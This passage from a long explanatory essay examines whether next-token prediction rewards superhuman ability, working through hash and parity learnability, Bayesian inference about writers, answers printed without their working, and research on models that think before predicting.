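This is strong evidence about ordinary training but not a proof that gradient descent can never learn parity. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon pointed out in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) that the gradients on individual examples contain enough information to reconstruct the rule. They believed that gradient descent could succeed with carefully chosen starting weights. However, language models don't start training from weights designed to solve parity.

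Networks can learn small hidden subsets. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 network configurations on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with hidden subsets of two, three or four. Every configuration had at least one learning rate at which it reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. A transformer also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples. For most networks, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped rapidly.

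Training seems to make progress during those plateaus rather than search blindly. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million trials, whereas a random search would sometimes have succeeded early. They traced the learning to a slight difference in the average gradient between the relevant bits and the others. Repeated steps amplify this difference long before the error falls, so a flat loss curve doesn't prove that training has stalled. The number of steps needed grew roughly as a power of the string length, with an exponent proportional to the size of the subset, and the growth became steeper for longer strings. If the subset contains half the bits, this kind of learning soon becomes infeasible as the strings get longer.

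The theorem doesn't rule out learning SHA-256, because its bound concerns a rule drawn at random from a huge family and SHA-256 is one fixed function. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a parity rule known in advance isn't hard, since the designer can choose a network that suits it. But each bit of a digest depends on the whole text, so it seems much more like a parity over a large subset of bits than over a small one. If a network with ordinary starting weights correlated usefully with the digest, that would also be a sign of a weakness in the hash.

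Training on intermediate answers can make a problem easier to learn. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed networks sets of images, each with a single line sloping up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. Networks trained only on the final answer learned much more slowly than networks also trained on the slope of each line, and with large sets they made no progress, though they got 20,000 training steps and the others got 2,500. Similarly, a document that printed the eight words after every round of SHA-256 would let a predictor learn from each round separately. Ordinary pairs of text and digest omit those intermediate words.

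Multiplication shows a milder form of the problem. University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* found that standard fine-tuning left models below 1% accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers, because training settled on a solution that ignored long-range dependencies between digits. A different method, implicit chain of thought, did better. The finding concerns one way of training and is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do today.

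### Computing a hash with written steps

A language model can sometimes work through a whole hash if it has somewhere to keep intermediate results. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on MD5, which also has 64 rounds but keeps only four 32-bit words of state. External tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and carry the four words from one call to the next. Pai and Xian avoided famous strings whose digests the model might have memorised.

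On one provider's servers, the model returned a digest in 34 of 105 sessions, and 21 of those digests were correct. Some of the sessions without a digest were abandoned development runs. Pai and Xian emphasise the 62% success rate among completed runs, but only a fifth of all sessions produced a correct digest. On a second provider's servers, neither of the two completed runs was correct. Even so, the correct runs required very reliable copying, since 99% accuracy per step would give only about a 14% chance of getting through 196 steps without an error.

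The most relevant result for prediction is that the same model, given the same input, usually failed within the first 12 to 24 steps when its own earlier reasoning was removed from its context. In another version, copies of the model replaced the arithmetic tools, with a majority vote of three on each operation, and together they could still compute a digest from scratch. Unlike the model in these tests, a base model in training can't write down a value and read it again between a text and the first character of its digest. There seems to be no comparable published test of SHA-256, with or without written steps.

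### Decisive or far-fetched

Yudkowsky had made the same argument before his post, in the comments on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* on the forum LessWrong. His first example there was a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A commenter defending the examples called them "folk theorems" and said that any limit on the resulting system would come from the training process, since the objective itself has none.

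Another commenter agreed that reversing hashes shows the objective to be "technically vastly superhuman", but thought such far-fetched examples might give the impression that no superhuman ability is realistically on its way. They listed abilities that seemed within reach, such as picking up statistical regularities nobody has thought about, or producing in one pass the kind of text that people have to revise at length.

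The disagreement continued in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One reader thought it was irrelevant how capable a near-perfect predictor would be, because nothing suggested that networks of a realistic size could get that good. Another replied that the post was about the gradient of the loss at human level, and that in these examples the gradient obviously points towards abilities beyond human ones.

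That answer is wrong for hashes. Some weights would give a lower loss, but the gradient at the weights of a human-level predictor almost certainly doesn't point toward them. Like the factoring line, the hash example proves that the objective isn't capped at human ability, but it is poor evidence about what training will produce. Training is more likely to produce the abilities on the other commenter's list, because partial progress on them lowers the loss. For example, a predictor that recognises a writer's habits slightly better than any human reader has a slightly lower loss on that writer's next word.

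## An invented word: guessing what one particular person will say

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, someone asks you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Making up "mongo" takes you almost no effort. Yudkowsky then imagines a listener who has heard the first three words, and perhaps read your entire social media history, and who thinks there is a 20% chance you will say "mongo" next.

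### What the guess is worth

Suppose a second listener knows only that another nonsense word is coming and spreads probability evenly over a million possible words. That listener's loss on "mongo" is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. The listener who gave it 20% has a loss of log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, which is 17.6 bits less.

How much a good listener saves on average depends on the speaker. If you always choose among five words with equal probability, and the listener has worked out which five, the listener saves the full 17.6 bits on average. The remaining 2.3 bits come from your own randomness. But if you say "mongo" a fifth of the time and otherwise pick evenly from the million, even a perfect listener loses 16.7 bits on average and saves only 3.3. In both cases the listener gives "mongo" a probability of 20%, so one good guess isn't enough to tell which kind of speaker you are. Real people are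 probably somewhere in between, with favourite sounds and habits but also some randomness.

The sentence has been on the web since April 2023, so a model trained on later web text may predict this particular word because it has memorised the sentence. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* expected models to memorise any very hard sequence that comes up more than once in training.

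### Averaging over possible speakers

A predictor usually doesn't know who is speaking. The ideal response is to consider every candidate author, work out what each would say next, and weight these predictions by how likely each candidate is, given the text so far:

P(next word | prefix) = Σₐ P(next word | prefix, a) · P(a | prefix)

Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P(a | prefix) = P(a) · P(prefix | a) / Σ_b P(b) · P(prefix | b)

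P(a) is the probability of author a before any text appears. A candidate author becomes more probable when the prefix is the kind of thing that author would write.

Suppose the speaker is either Anna or Ben, and they are equally likely at the start. Anna ends 80% of her invented words in a vowel and Ben ends 20% of his that way, whatever words came before. The first three words end in n, a and a. Anna would produce one consonant ending and then two vowel endings with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128, and Ben with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. Anna is therefore four times as likely as Ben to be the speaker, so her probability is 80% and his is 20%. The probability that the next word ends in a vowel is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

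The table compares four predictors of the fourth word's ending, averaged over all the occasions on which the first three words end this way.

| Predictor | Probability of a vowel ending | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first three words | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Picks the likelier speaker and imitates her | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Averages over both speakers | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Knows who is speaking | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.72 |

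The speakers' own randomness accounts for 0.72 bits, which no predictor can remove. Another 0.18 bits arise because three words don't settle who is speaking. Only more text can remove this part, however intelligent the predictor is. After ten words, eight of them ending in a vowel, Anna is about 4,000 times as likely as Ben, and this part falls below a thousandth of a bit. For the predictor that ignores the first three words, only the remaining 0.10 bits are excess loss that better inference can remove. Picking Anna and imitating her removes less than half of that, because the prediction is overconfident whenever the speaker is Ben.

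Anna does none of this work, because she speaks out of habit. Yudkowsky claims that working out exactly who is talking is noticeably harder than saying "mongo", and that a predictor need not become a copy of the speaker to do it. He writes that you don't predict how a flint handaxe will chip by first acquiring the ability to behave like any handaxe and then picking the right one. The formula doesn't settle this, since it specifies the probabilities but not how a network computes them.

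A real network also has no list of candidate authors to go through. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) models each document as a hidden context drawn first, followed by words that depend on it. The context can include the text's topic and purpose as well as the person. For text built from hidden concepts, *I Predict Therefore I Am* proves that, under mild conditions, the internal representations a model learns from next-token prediction are approximately the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. Those probabilities are the weights in the formula, with concepts in place of authors. *What Should Embeddings Embed* reports experimental evidence for something similar. Its probes, which extract information from a network's internal values, recovered distributions over the hidden source of the text from trained transformers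 and recovered topic mixtures from large language models.

### How much a model can infer about a writer

Someone complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn," without naming a city. Melbourne is the city best known for the hook turn, a right turn from the far left lane, so a predictor that has learned this should give more probability to "tram" in the writer's next comment. United Nations University's *Privacy invasive inference capabilities of large language models uncovered* quotes the comment in its summary of a study by Staab and colleagues (2024).

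According to *SPARC* (2026), that study used 520 real Reddit profiles, hand-labelled with eight attributes, and showed that language models can infer personal information without having memorised the text. A model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of its first three up to 95% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labour and in 1/240 of the time. Because people supplied the labels, these figures measure agreement with human readers. They show that a model can do this work quickly for any number of strangers, but they can't show that it infers more from a text than a careful person does.

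The test also let the models write out their reasoning before answering, which a base model cannot do when it predicts the next word of a comment. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) prints a prompt adapted from the study. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert investigator, reason step by step through one author's comments and then give its top three guesses.

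*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a predictor. It reports an attack that estimated the ages of comment authors using only values from a model's recurrent state, which the model carries along as it reads. The attack had no access to the comments or the authors' names. Its average error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age, and it did better than that guess for 216 of the 300 authors. All 300 were invented people, and language-model agents wrote their comments to fit made-up profiles, so the error may be different for real writers. The result shows that the state contains information about the author after reading, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information to predict the next word.

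### When the text leaves the circumstances open

What people write depends on facts, intentions and goals that may not appear in the text. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, calls a prefix sufficient if also knowing these circumstances would not improve a reader's prediction of the next word. Any shortfall is the mutual information between the next word and the circumstances, given the prefix. For Anna and Ben after three words, it is the 0.18 bits that came from not knowing the speaker.

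Corielli then shows how a prefix can mislead even an ideal predictor. A hidden switch determines whether a source alternates strictly between 0 and 1 or tosses a fair coin for each digit. Suppose the coin has happened to produce 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the predictor assigns 90% probability to strict alternation. Its probability that the next digit is 1 is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. This prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, although the next digit is really a coin toss with an entropy of one bit. Corielli calls the difference a sufficiency gap. More training can't close it, because the predictor's probabilities are already the best available over all the occasions on which such a prefix occurs.

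An outside signal can overturn the predictor's belief in the strict rule. Suppose a signal reports the position of the switch and is right with probability γ. If it indicates the coin, the predictor will consider the coin more likely than the rule only if γ is greater than the probability it first gave the rule, here 0.9. A signal that is right 80% of the time lowers the probability of the rule to 69%, and one that is right 95% of the time lowers it to 32%. Corielli adds that the predictor must also have learned what the signal means.

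In Yudkowsky's example, the speaker's social media history is evidence about which word they will invent. Whether a real predictor has such evidence depends on the document. For a famous author, training may have stored years of habits in the model's weights. When a stranger writes a forum post, the model starts with almost no evidence about them, so most of the loss on the first invented word would remain even for a very intelligent predictor.

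### Harder than being a human?

Yudkowsky concluded from his examples that GPT models' training task is harder than being an actual human, which he called "naked mathematical truth." He added that it would therefore be surprising if the models ended up thinking the way humans do. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments the next day that next-token prediction isn't capped at human intelligence, but he thought Yudkowsky's comparison was wrong.

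Kulveit argued that part of what a brain does is predict its own sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of his analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper on the detection of the Higgs particle, which required the friend's brain to model the outcomes of a very large number of particle collisions. With unlimited resources, he argued, predicting the senses and predicting the internet would both mean understanding everything that can be understood. He thought people and language models differ in what they have to predict, how they are built and how much computation they have.

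Alexander makes the same comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He relies on predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. For example, someone who meets a tiger can best predict what happens next by knowing that tigers pounce. He calls this a very close but not exact analogue of next-token training. One difference is that a person can act to make sensory input easier to predict, for instance by closing both eyes, whereas a language model in training cannot choose its documents. Kulveit (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, discusses this difference in terms of active inference, the theory that organisms reduce prediction error by acting as well as by learning. He describes language models as atypical cases, in which the loop between acting and perceiving is not yet closed.

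Yudkowsky answered that he had not compared the training task with every kind of work a brain could be said to do. He meant that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task." Kulveit called the comparison a "type error" because a task and a creature are different kinds of thing. He said it makes sense only if each task is given a level of performance, and then the ordering no longer holds. People can't predict web text as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, and GPT-4 can't do what a typical person does. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number that no person could remember, but nobody concludes that the phone is more intelligent.

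Yudkowsky then restated that he was rebutting the argument for a human ceiling. He agreed that the broader claim, that the models' training task is harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, "is just false". Kulveit accepted the reply to the ceiling argument but not the reasoning in the post.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that we can learn little about a system that is far from perfect from how hard its task is to do perfectly. He described a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, yet a player who wins a third of the time has still achieved nothing. Christiano thought that matching GPT-4's loss on its task was probably much easier than matching a person's performance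 at being human.

*Voting results for the 2023 review* ranks Yudkowsky's post 35th in LessWrong's yearly review, in which the forum's members reassess older posts. One reviewer accused him of switching between a false claim, that the training task is harder than the task of being a human, and a weaker but true one, that human ability isn't enough for the training task. The reviewer pointed out that more intelligent people are better at the tasks of a human life, so those tasks also leave room for more than human intelligence. Another reviewer thought the post's conclusion was correct but its argument invalid, and attributed its high score to the author's fame. A third expected language models to be a dead end but still voted for the post because its point was valid and easy to understand. A defender read the disputed sentence as saying that the training task, like most tasks, leaves room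 for improvement beyond human ability, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

On that reading the sentence is true, but it doesn't distinguish language models from people. It does answer the ceiling argument. One commenter had met skilled Google engineers who believed in the ceiling until they heard the hash example.

The invented word is weaker evidence than the hash that the objective rewards superhuman ability, because nobody knows how much of the loss on "mongo" comes from the speaker's own randomness. Kulveit thought that giving it a 20% probability would take so much data and computation that even a superintelligence couldn't do it, and that a mind with limited resources wouldn't bother with such strings. He is probably right about the word. But by the same reasoning, such a mind has grounds to make easier inferences about a writer's age, city, education and habits, which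 lower the loss on thousands of ordinary words even when they are only partly right.

Yudkowsky's inference that the models would think unlike humans doesn't follow from the difficulty of the task. The reviewer who accused him of shifting claims noted that the inference depends on whether the task is different. Christiano agreed that the models would think in very unhuman ways, and proposed a test of how much they rely on human thinking. One can ask a model to predict how a news story will end, or to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the ending. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take.

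## An answer printed before its reasoning

Many texts give a result without the work behind it. Someone may spend an afternoon on a problem and write down one number, which a base model must predict in a single forward pass.

Ilya Sutskever used a similar case to explain why predicting the next word better should mean understanding a text better. He was talking to Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). In the edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to say the criminal's name, which the model has to predict.

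Suppose ten characters could have committed the crime. A predictor that gives each the same probability has a loss of 3.3 bits on the culprit's name. Working out that five have alibis lowers the loss by one bit, and a predictor that puts 90% on the right character has a loss of only 0.15 bits. Unlike the rounds of a hash, each deduction lowers the loss by itself, so training can reward a predictor that makes only some of the deductions.

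The novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant clues that fit, whereas the reader has to infer the name from the clues. Factoring has the same structure, except that a novelist usually wants the reader to have a fair chance. She also wants to surprise the reader, and if the clues fit two suspects equally well, one bit of the loss is irreducible. With a famous novel, a model may not need to deduce the culprit, because reviews and plot summaries in its training data name them.

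A base model runs one forward pass for every token of the novel, perhaps 100,000, so it does a great deal of computation before the last page. As with the hash, though, a longer text doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. The values the network computed while reading chapter three stay the same when it reads chapter twenty. A person who learns in chapter twenty that the murderer was left-handed can go back and reread chapter three. The network must already have stored the relevant detail, or else find it and combine it with the rest in a few layers.

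Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) argue in *Quiet-STaR* that almost all text contains implicit reasoning, including the steps that a proof leaves unstated. For example, a proof might contain the sentence "Since n is odd, n⁴ − 1 is divisible by 16." The expression n⁴ − 1 equals (n − 1)(n + 1)(n² + 1), and all three factors are even, so their product is divisible by 8. Since n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, one of them is a multiple of 4, which gives 16. A predictor that has only worked out that n⁴ − 1 is even might expect "2" where the author wrote "16", and one that has only found the three even factors might expect "8". Either number would also make the sentence true.

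### The loss on an answer with and without its steps

A school buys 47 boxes of 16 pencils and hands out 385 of them. A donor then doubles what is left, and the school buys 129 more. How many pencils does it have? The working has four steps:

47 × 16 = 752
752 − 385 = 367
367 × 2 = 734
734 + 129 = 863

For simplicity, let each number be one token. The question determines the answer, so the entropy of "863" is zero whether or not the author prints the steps. If the steps come before the answer, a predictor only has to add 734 and 129. If the author writes the answer straight after the question, the predictor has to do all four operations in one pass, and each after the first needs the result of the one before.

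A network that can't do this can still take shortcuts. The last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits in the question: 7 × 6 ends in 2, subtracting 5 gives 7, doubling gives 4, and adding 9 gives 3. The network could store this as a table, because there are only 10,000 combinations of last digits. A table for the whole answer would need more than six billion entries to cover every question of this form with numbers of the same length. The network can also estimate the answer by rounding. 50 × 16 is 800, subtracting 400 leaves 400, doubling gives 800, and adding 130 gives 930. If the network uses this estimate to place the answer between 800 and 950, only 15 candidates end in 3.

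| Steps on the page? | What the predictor works out | Loss on "863" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No | that the answer has three digits | 9.8 |
| No | also the last digit | 6.5 |
| No | also the rough size | 3.9 |
| No | all four operations | 0 |
| Yes | the last addition | 0 |

When the steps are printed, the predictor reads each intermediate result as input to its first layer instead of computing it. Even a predictor that can do only one operation per pass then predicts 752, 367 and 734 correctly, although it may lose some bits on how the author words the solution. If the author leaves the steps out, the same predictor loses several bits on the answer.

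An answer key leaves out much more of the reasoning. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination gives strong school students three hours for 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Suppose a document prints a problem followed immediately by its answer. A predictor that can't solve the problem has a loss of about 10 bits on the answer, and removing that loss requires solving it. Contestants have an average of 12 minutes per problem and may still fail.

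When several lines of reasoning are possible, an ideal predictor has to weigh them all, as it does the possible speakers of an invented word:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) · P(answer | reasoning, question)

According to *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), models do poorly on complex problems when they predict the answer directly from the question, and better when they produce the reasoning first. In the pencil example, every correct line of reasoning leads to 863, so summing over them is trivial once the predictor can calculate. In the detective novel, one reading of the clues leads to the doctor and another to the gardener, and a single forward pass has to approximate the sum over all the readings without writing any of them out.

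### A checker that looks at the next k tokens

Theory can show when a model with a low loss must get such answers right. Cao and Vempala's main theorem uses a checker, which they call a next-k-token distinguisher. The checker reads a prefix and the k tokens after it, and outputs 0 or 1. For the pencil problem, it could redo the calculation and output 1 if the answer is wrong. Its advantage, α, is how much more often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations than on real ones, averaged over all positions in a document.

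Cao and Vempala first prove that anyone can use a checker with an advantage to lower the model's loss. Suppose a checker rejects 20% of a model's 20-token continuations and none of the real ones, so its advantage α is 0.2 and the block length k is 20. They multiply the probability of every rejected continuation by e^−α, here 0.82, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. The accepted continuations, which include the real one, become 3.8% more probable, so the loss on the 20 tokens falls by 0.053 bits. In general, applying this to each block of k tokens lowers the average loss per token by at least α²/(4k) nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. In the example, this bound is about a quarter of the actual reduction.

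A language model gives probabilities for single tokens, so the improved model must convert the new probabilities of whole blocks into next-token probabilities. It lists every possible block of k tokens, computes the reweighted probability of each, and adds up the probabilities of the blocks that match the text so far and continue with a given token. Cao and Vempala show that a recurrent neural network (RNN) can do this. An RNN reads text one token at a time and keeps a set of internal values as its memory. Theirs can also run for as many internal steps as it needs before each prediction.

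The simplest construction needs two copies of the old network, one to keep track of the real text and one to try out continuations, so the size doubles with every improvement. A better construction duplicates only the old network's memory. The new network is then larger than the old one by the combined size of the old memory, the checker and the checker's memory, plus 7k + 25 nodes.

Cao and Vempala's other main idea removes the need to know the checker. They use a list of increasing network sizes, spaced so that the improved version of any network fits into the next size, and suppose that training finds the network with the lowest loss at each size. If some checker had an advantage above ε over the best network of one size, the best network of the next size would have a loss at least ε²/4k lower. The loss starts no higher than the logarithm of the number of possible tokens and can't fall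 below zero, so it can drop by this much only a limited number of times. With two possible tokens, k = 20 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 5,500. Cao and Vempala draw the starting size at random from a list ten times as long as the limit. With probability at least 90%, the loss doesn't drop that much at the next size, so no allowed checker has an advantage above ε over the best network of the starting size.

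The theorem considers checkers that are themselves RNNs with at most ℓ nodes and a running time of at most τ. The trained network then has

size: O((k²/ε⁴) · (ℓ + k))
running time: τ · (k·2ᵏ)^O(k/ε²)

Here O(…) means "at most a constant times". The network's size grows in proportion to the size of the checker and the cube of k, and doesn't depend on the length of the document. The running time grows exponentially with k, because the improved network has to try every block of k tokens. With two possible tokens and k = 20, each improvement multiplies the running time by about 21 million. A network with few nodes can therefore satisfy the theorem even for a number followed by its prime factors, but only by running for an impractically long time. Cao and Vempala think the exponential time is unavoidable for some hard texts. For more structured texts, they expect that methods such as dynamic programming,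 which reuses the answers to smaller problems, could replace trying every block.

The paper illustrates the theorem with multi-step arithmetic and logical deductions that a small RNN can check. A large enough network with minimal loss will produce derivations of up to k tokens that such a checker can hardly tell from correct ones. The same should hold for an answer printed without its steps, provided a small RNN can redo the calculation within the time τ. If a model skips that calculation and often gives wrong answers, a slightly larger network could reach a lower loss.

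The relation also holds in the other direction, however powerful the checker. If the model's excess loss per token is δ, in natural-log units, no checker of k-token windows can have an advantage above √(kδ/2). For k = 20 and δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.1.

The theorem assumes a network that can compute for as long as it needs on each token, but a real base model is a transformer with a fixed number of layers. If the checker needs 50 dependent steps to redo a calculation and the transformer has room for 30, making the transformer larger without adding layers may not help. The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss for its size, but the experiments on hidden parities show that gradient descent can miss it by a wide margin.

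The advantage is also an average over all positions, so the guarantee is weak for rare kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is an answer printed without its reasoning. With k = 20, at most 20 windows contain any one such answer, so even if the model got every answer wrong, a checker that looked only for these errors would have an advantage of at most 0.002. Ruling out that checker requires an ε below that advantage, which makes the factor 1/ε⁴ in the size bound more than 60 billion.

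### Thinking before predicting

Huang asked Sutskever whether a model learns to reason by predicting words like the murderer's name. Sutskever replied that reasoning isn't very well defined, but it might mean thinking a little longer and getting a better answer. He said that asking a network to think out loud had worked very well, and it remained to be seen how far "the basic neural network" would go without it.

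Several groups have since trained models to write a thought before predicting the next token of an existing text. Zelikman and colleagues note that in principle this can't improve on a language model that predicts perfectly. The model produces the thought from the prefix, so the thought adds no information about what the author wrote and can't lower the irreducible loss. If the loss on a token falls when a model thinks first, the model had at least that much excess loss without thinking. These experiments can therefore measure how much of the loss comes from too little time to compute.

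*Quiet-STaR* (2024) continued training Mistral 7B, a base model with about 7 billion weights, on ordinary and mathematical web pages. The model wrote a short hidden thought after every token. At first these thoughts made predictions worse, so a small added network set how much to rely on the prediction made with the thought versus the one made without it. Each thought's reward was the log-probability the model gave the next few real tokens after it, minus the average for other thoughts at the same position. The tokens marking the start and end of a thought began with the same internal representation as the dash, which writers often use for a pause.

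After this training, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems like the one about pencils, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. It was still a weak reasoner, since it got most of the school problems wrong. Neither test was part of the training, and longer thoughts gave larger gains. The thoughts helped disproportionately with tokens that were hard to predict, which fits the idea that most words need no reasoning.

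*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger model and much longer thoughts. The model reads a text up to some point, reasons at length about what might come next, and then makes a guess. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the real continuation and 0 otherwise. The texts were 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and a small model first removed the positions where the next token was easy to predict. The starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was already a reasoning model. The table gives the share of next tokens it guessed correctly in 200 held-out texts. The three columns are for positions where its uncertainty was above a low, a medium and a high threshold.

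| How the model predicts | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, before the new training | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| After thinking, before the new training | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After thinking, after the new training | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Before the new training, thinking first made predictions much worse, even for a model that had learned to reason about mathematics problems. Afterwards, thinking first scored three to four points higher than direct prediction, and the model matched a direct predictor more than twice its size. All of the text was competition mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary web pages. Unlike log loss, the reward also doesn't encourage accurate probabilities, so the model learns to name the most likely token and its accuracy can rise without its probabilities improving.

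*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward that does follow log loss. The reward for each thought is the log probability that the model gives the real next token after thinking, minus the log probability that a slowly updated copy of the model gives it without thinking. Averaged over the real text, the reward equals the amount by which thinking lowers the loss.

A model that writes only one thought before each prediction still does worse than one that averages over many. Suppose that half of a model's thoughts lead it to give the real next word a probability of 0.9, and the other half lead it to give 0.1. If it uses one thought at a time, its average loss is 1.74 bits. If it averages the two predictions first, it gives the word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of one bit. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that averaging first is never worse, so their objective underestimates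 what thinking could achieve.

They also criticise Dong and colleagues for starting with a model that already reasons well, because it can't show whether the method would help a base model. Their own test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has had no training in reasoning. They compared the original model with a version given ordinary training on another billion tokens and a version trained with thoughts on the same tokens. The average benchmark scores were 30.3%, 30.9% and 36.0% respectively. The version trained with thoughts kept its advantage when the ordinary version saw 35 times as much text, to make up for the computation that thinking uses.

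Most of that advantage came from science and general knowledge. Thoughts made little difference in mathematics, where the average rose from 24.4% to 30.8% with ordinary training and to 31.7% with thoughts. In science, the average fell from 34.5% to 32.0% with ordinary training but rose to 39.7% with thoughts. Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-weight model, gained much more. Its overall average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%, though its score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6% to 57.2%. Its science average rose by 23 points after too little extra training to have taught it that much science, so thinking probably helped it use knowledge it already had.

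Later work tries to get the benefit with less computation. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in increasingly difficult stages. In the last stage, reinforcement learning moves the model from thinking before each token to ordinary next-token prediction, so that the reasoning happens in the forward pass instead of in written thoughts. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) adds extra steps to the training data only at positions where the model gave the real next token a probability below some threshold. In each extra step, the network runs once more on its own internal values instead of on a word, and it writes nothing down. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* concerns models that can fill in the blanks of a text in any order. While such a model predicts one blank, it also computes tentative values for the others without printing them, which helps when the blanks constrain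 each other, as in a Sudoku.

All of these methods except the one by Dong and colleagues aim to give the real text a higher probability, as ordinary training does. Where they lower the loss, the one-pass model's loss must have been above the minimum, at least partly because its amount of computation was fixed.

### Answering with and without written working

Dong and colleagues also gave the same reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, two tests in both modes. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects, it scored 48.4% when it answered directly and 68.9% when it could first write up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions from 285 fields, the scores were 32.0% and 36.1%. A larger model from the same family, with 32 billion weights, scored 56.5% and 37.2% on the two tests when it answered directly. On MMLU-Pro, more than doubling the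 weights therefore added about eight points, while writing out reasoning added about twenty. On SuperGPQA, the larger model answering directly did slightly better than the smaller one did with reasoning, perhaps because the questions depend more on specialised knowledge that a larger network can store.

These results show how much a single pass can leave undone, but they don't convert directly into bits of loss. A multiple-choice test lists the right answer among the options, whereas a predictor has to find it among all possible continuations. The model was also trained further after its base stage, so its direct answers aren't those of a pure predictor. Still, 48% is far above chance on a test with up to ten options per question, so one forward pass can do much of the work that a question's author expects people to do on paper.

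### What the mathematics of reasoning models shows

By 2026 the most striking mathematical results from AI came from reasoning models, and some went beyond what any person had done. These results are only weak evidence that predicting human text leads to superhuman ability, because the models had two advantages that a base model lacks when it predicts an answer.

One is time. With the 200 serial steps per token assumed in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a model that writes 12,288 tokens of working has up to about 2.5 million steps in a row, since each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. It can also write down intermediate results and start again when it detects an error. It is in a position much more like a mathematician with a notepad than a base model predicting an answer key.

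The other advantage is a different reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is right. The model can earn this reward with a solution that no person has ever written, so human text doesn't limit what the training can teach. The successes of reasoning models don't show whether prediction alone would have taught the same thing.

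The two kinds of training can have opposite effects. Dong and colleagues' reasoning model scored 51.2% on a set of hard mathematics questions. Further ordinary next-token training on the competition solutions lowered its score to 10.7%, but training it on the same texts to think before guessing each token raised the score to 56.3%. The corpus was small, and published solutions leave out the false starts and checks that a reasoning model writes down, so ordinary training may have taught the model to imitate finished solutions and skip that work.

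Reasoning models do provide some evidence about their base models, because reinforcement learning starts from steps that the base model can already take. A model that couldn't do single steps of algebra would rarely reach a right answer, leaving little for the reward to reinforce. Hatamizadeh and colleagues put all three versions of their small model through identical further training, including reinforcement learning. The version that had learned to think while predicting text was still ahead at the end, at 42.5% against 39.9% for the version that had continued ordinary training. Success with long written reasoning therefore suggests that the base model had learned many short steps well, but it doesn't show how many of those steps fit into one forward pass.

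Asking a reasoning model to answer without writing out its reasoning comes closer to the question, but it isn't a clean test of prediction either. Reinforcement learning changes the same weights that the single pass uses, and *Fast Quiet-STaR* shows that developers can train a model to do in one pass what it used to write out. The most direct evidence would be a base model's loss on answers printed without their reasoning, for problems newer than its training data so that it could not have seen the answers.

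## The results section of a scientific paper

The answer to the pencil problem follows from the problem itself, so enough computation can remove all the loss on it. In a scientific paper, the researchers saw the results, but the predictor has to infer them from what it knows about the world, because the methods section doesn't determine them. Cleo Nardo argues in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* that a perfect model of internet text would have to model everything that causes the text, including both the writers and the world they write about.

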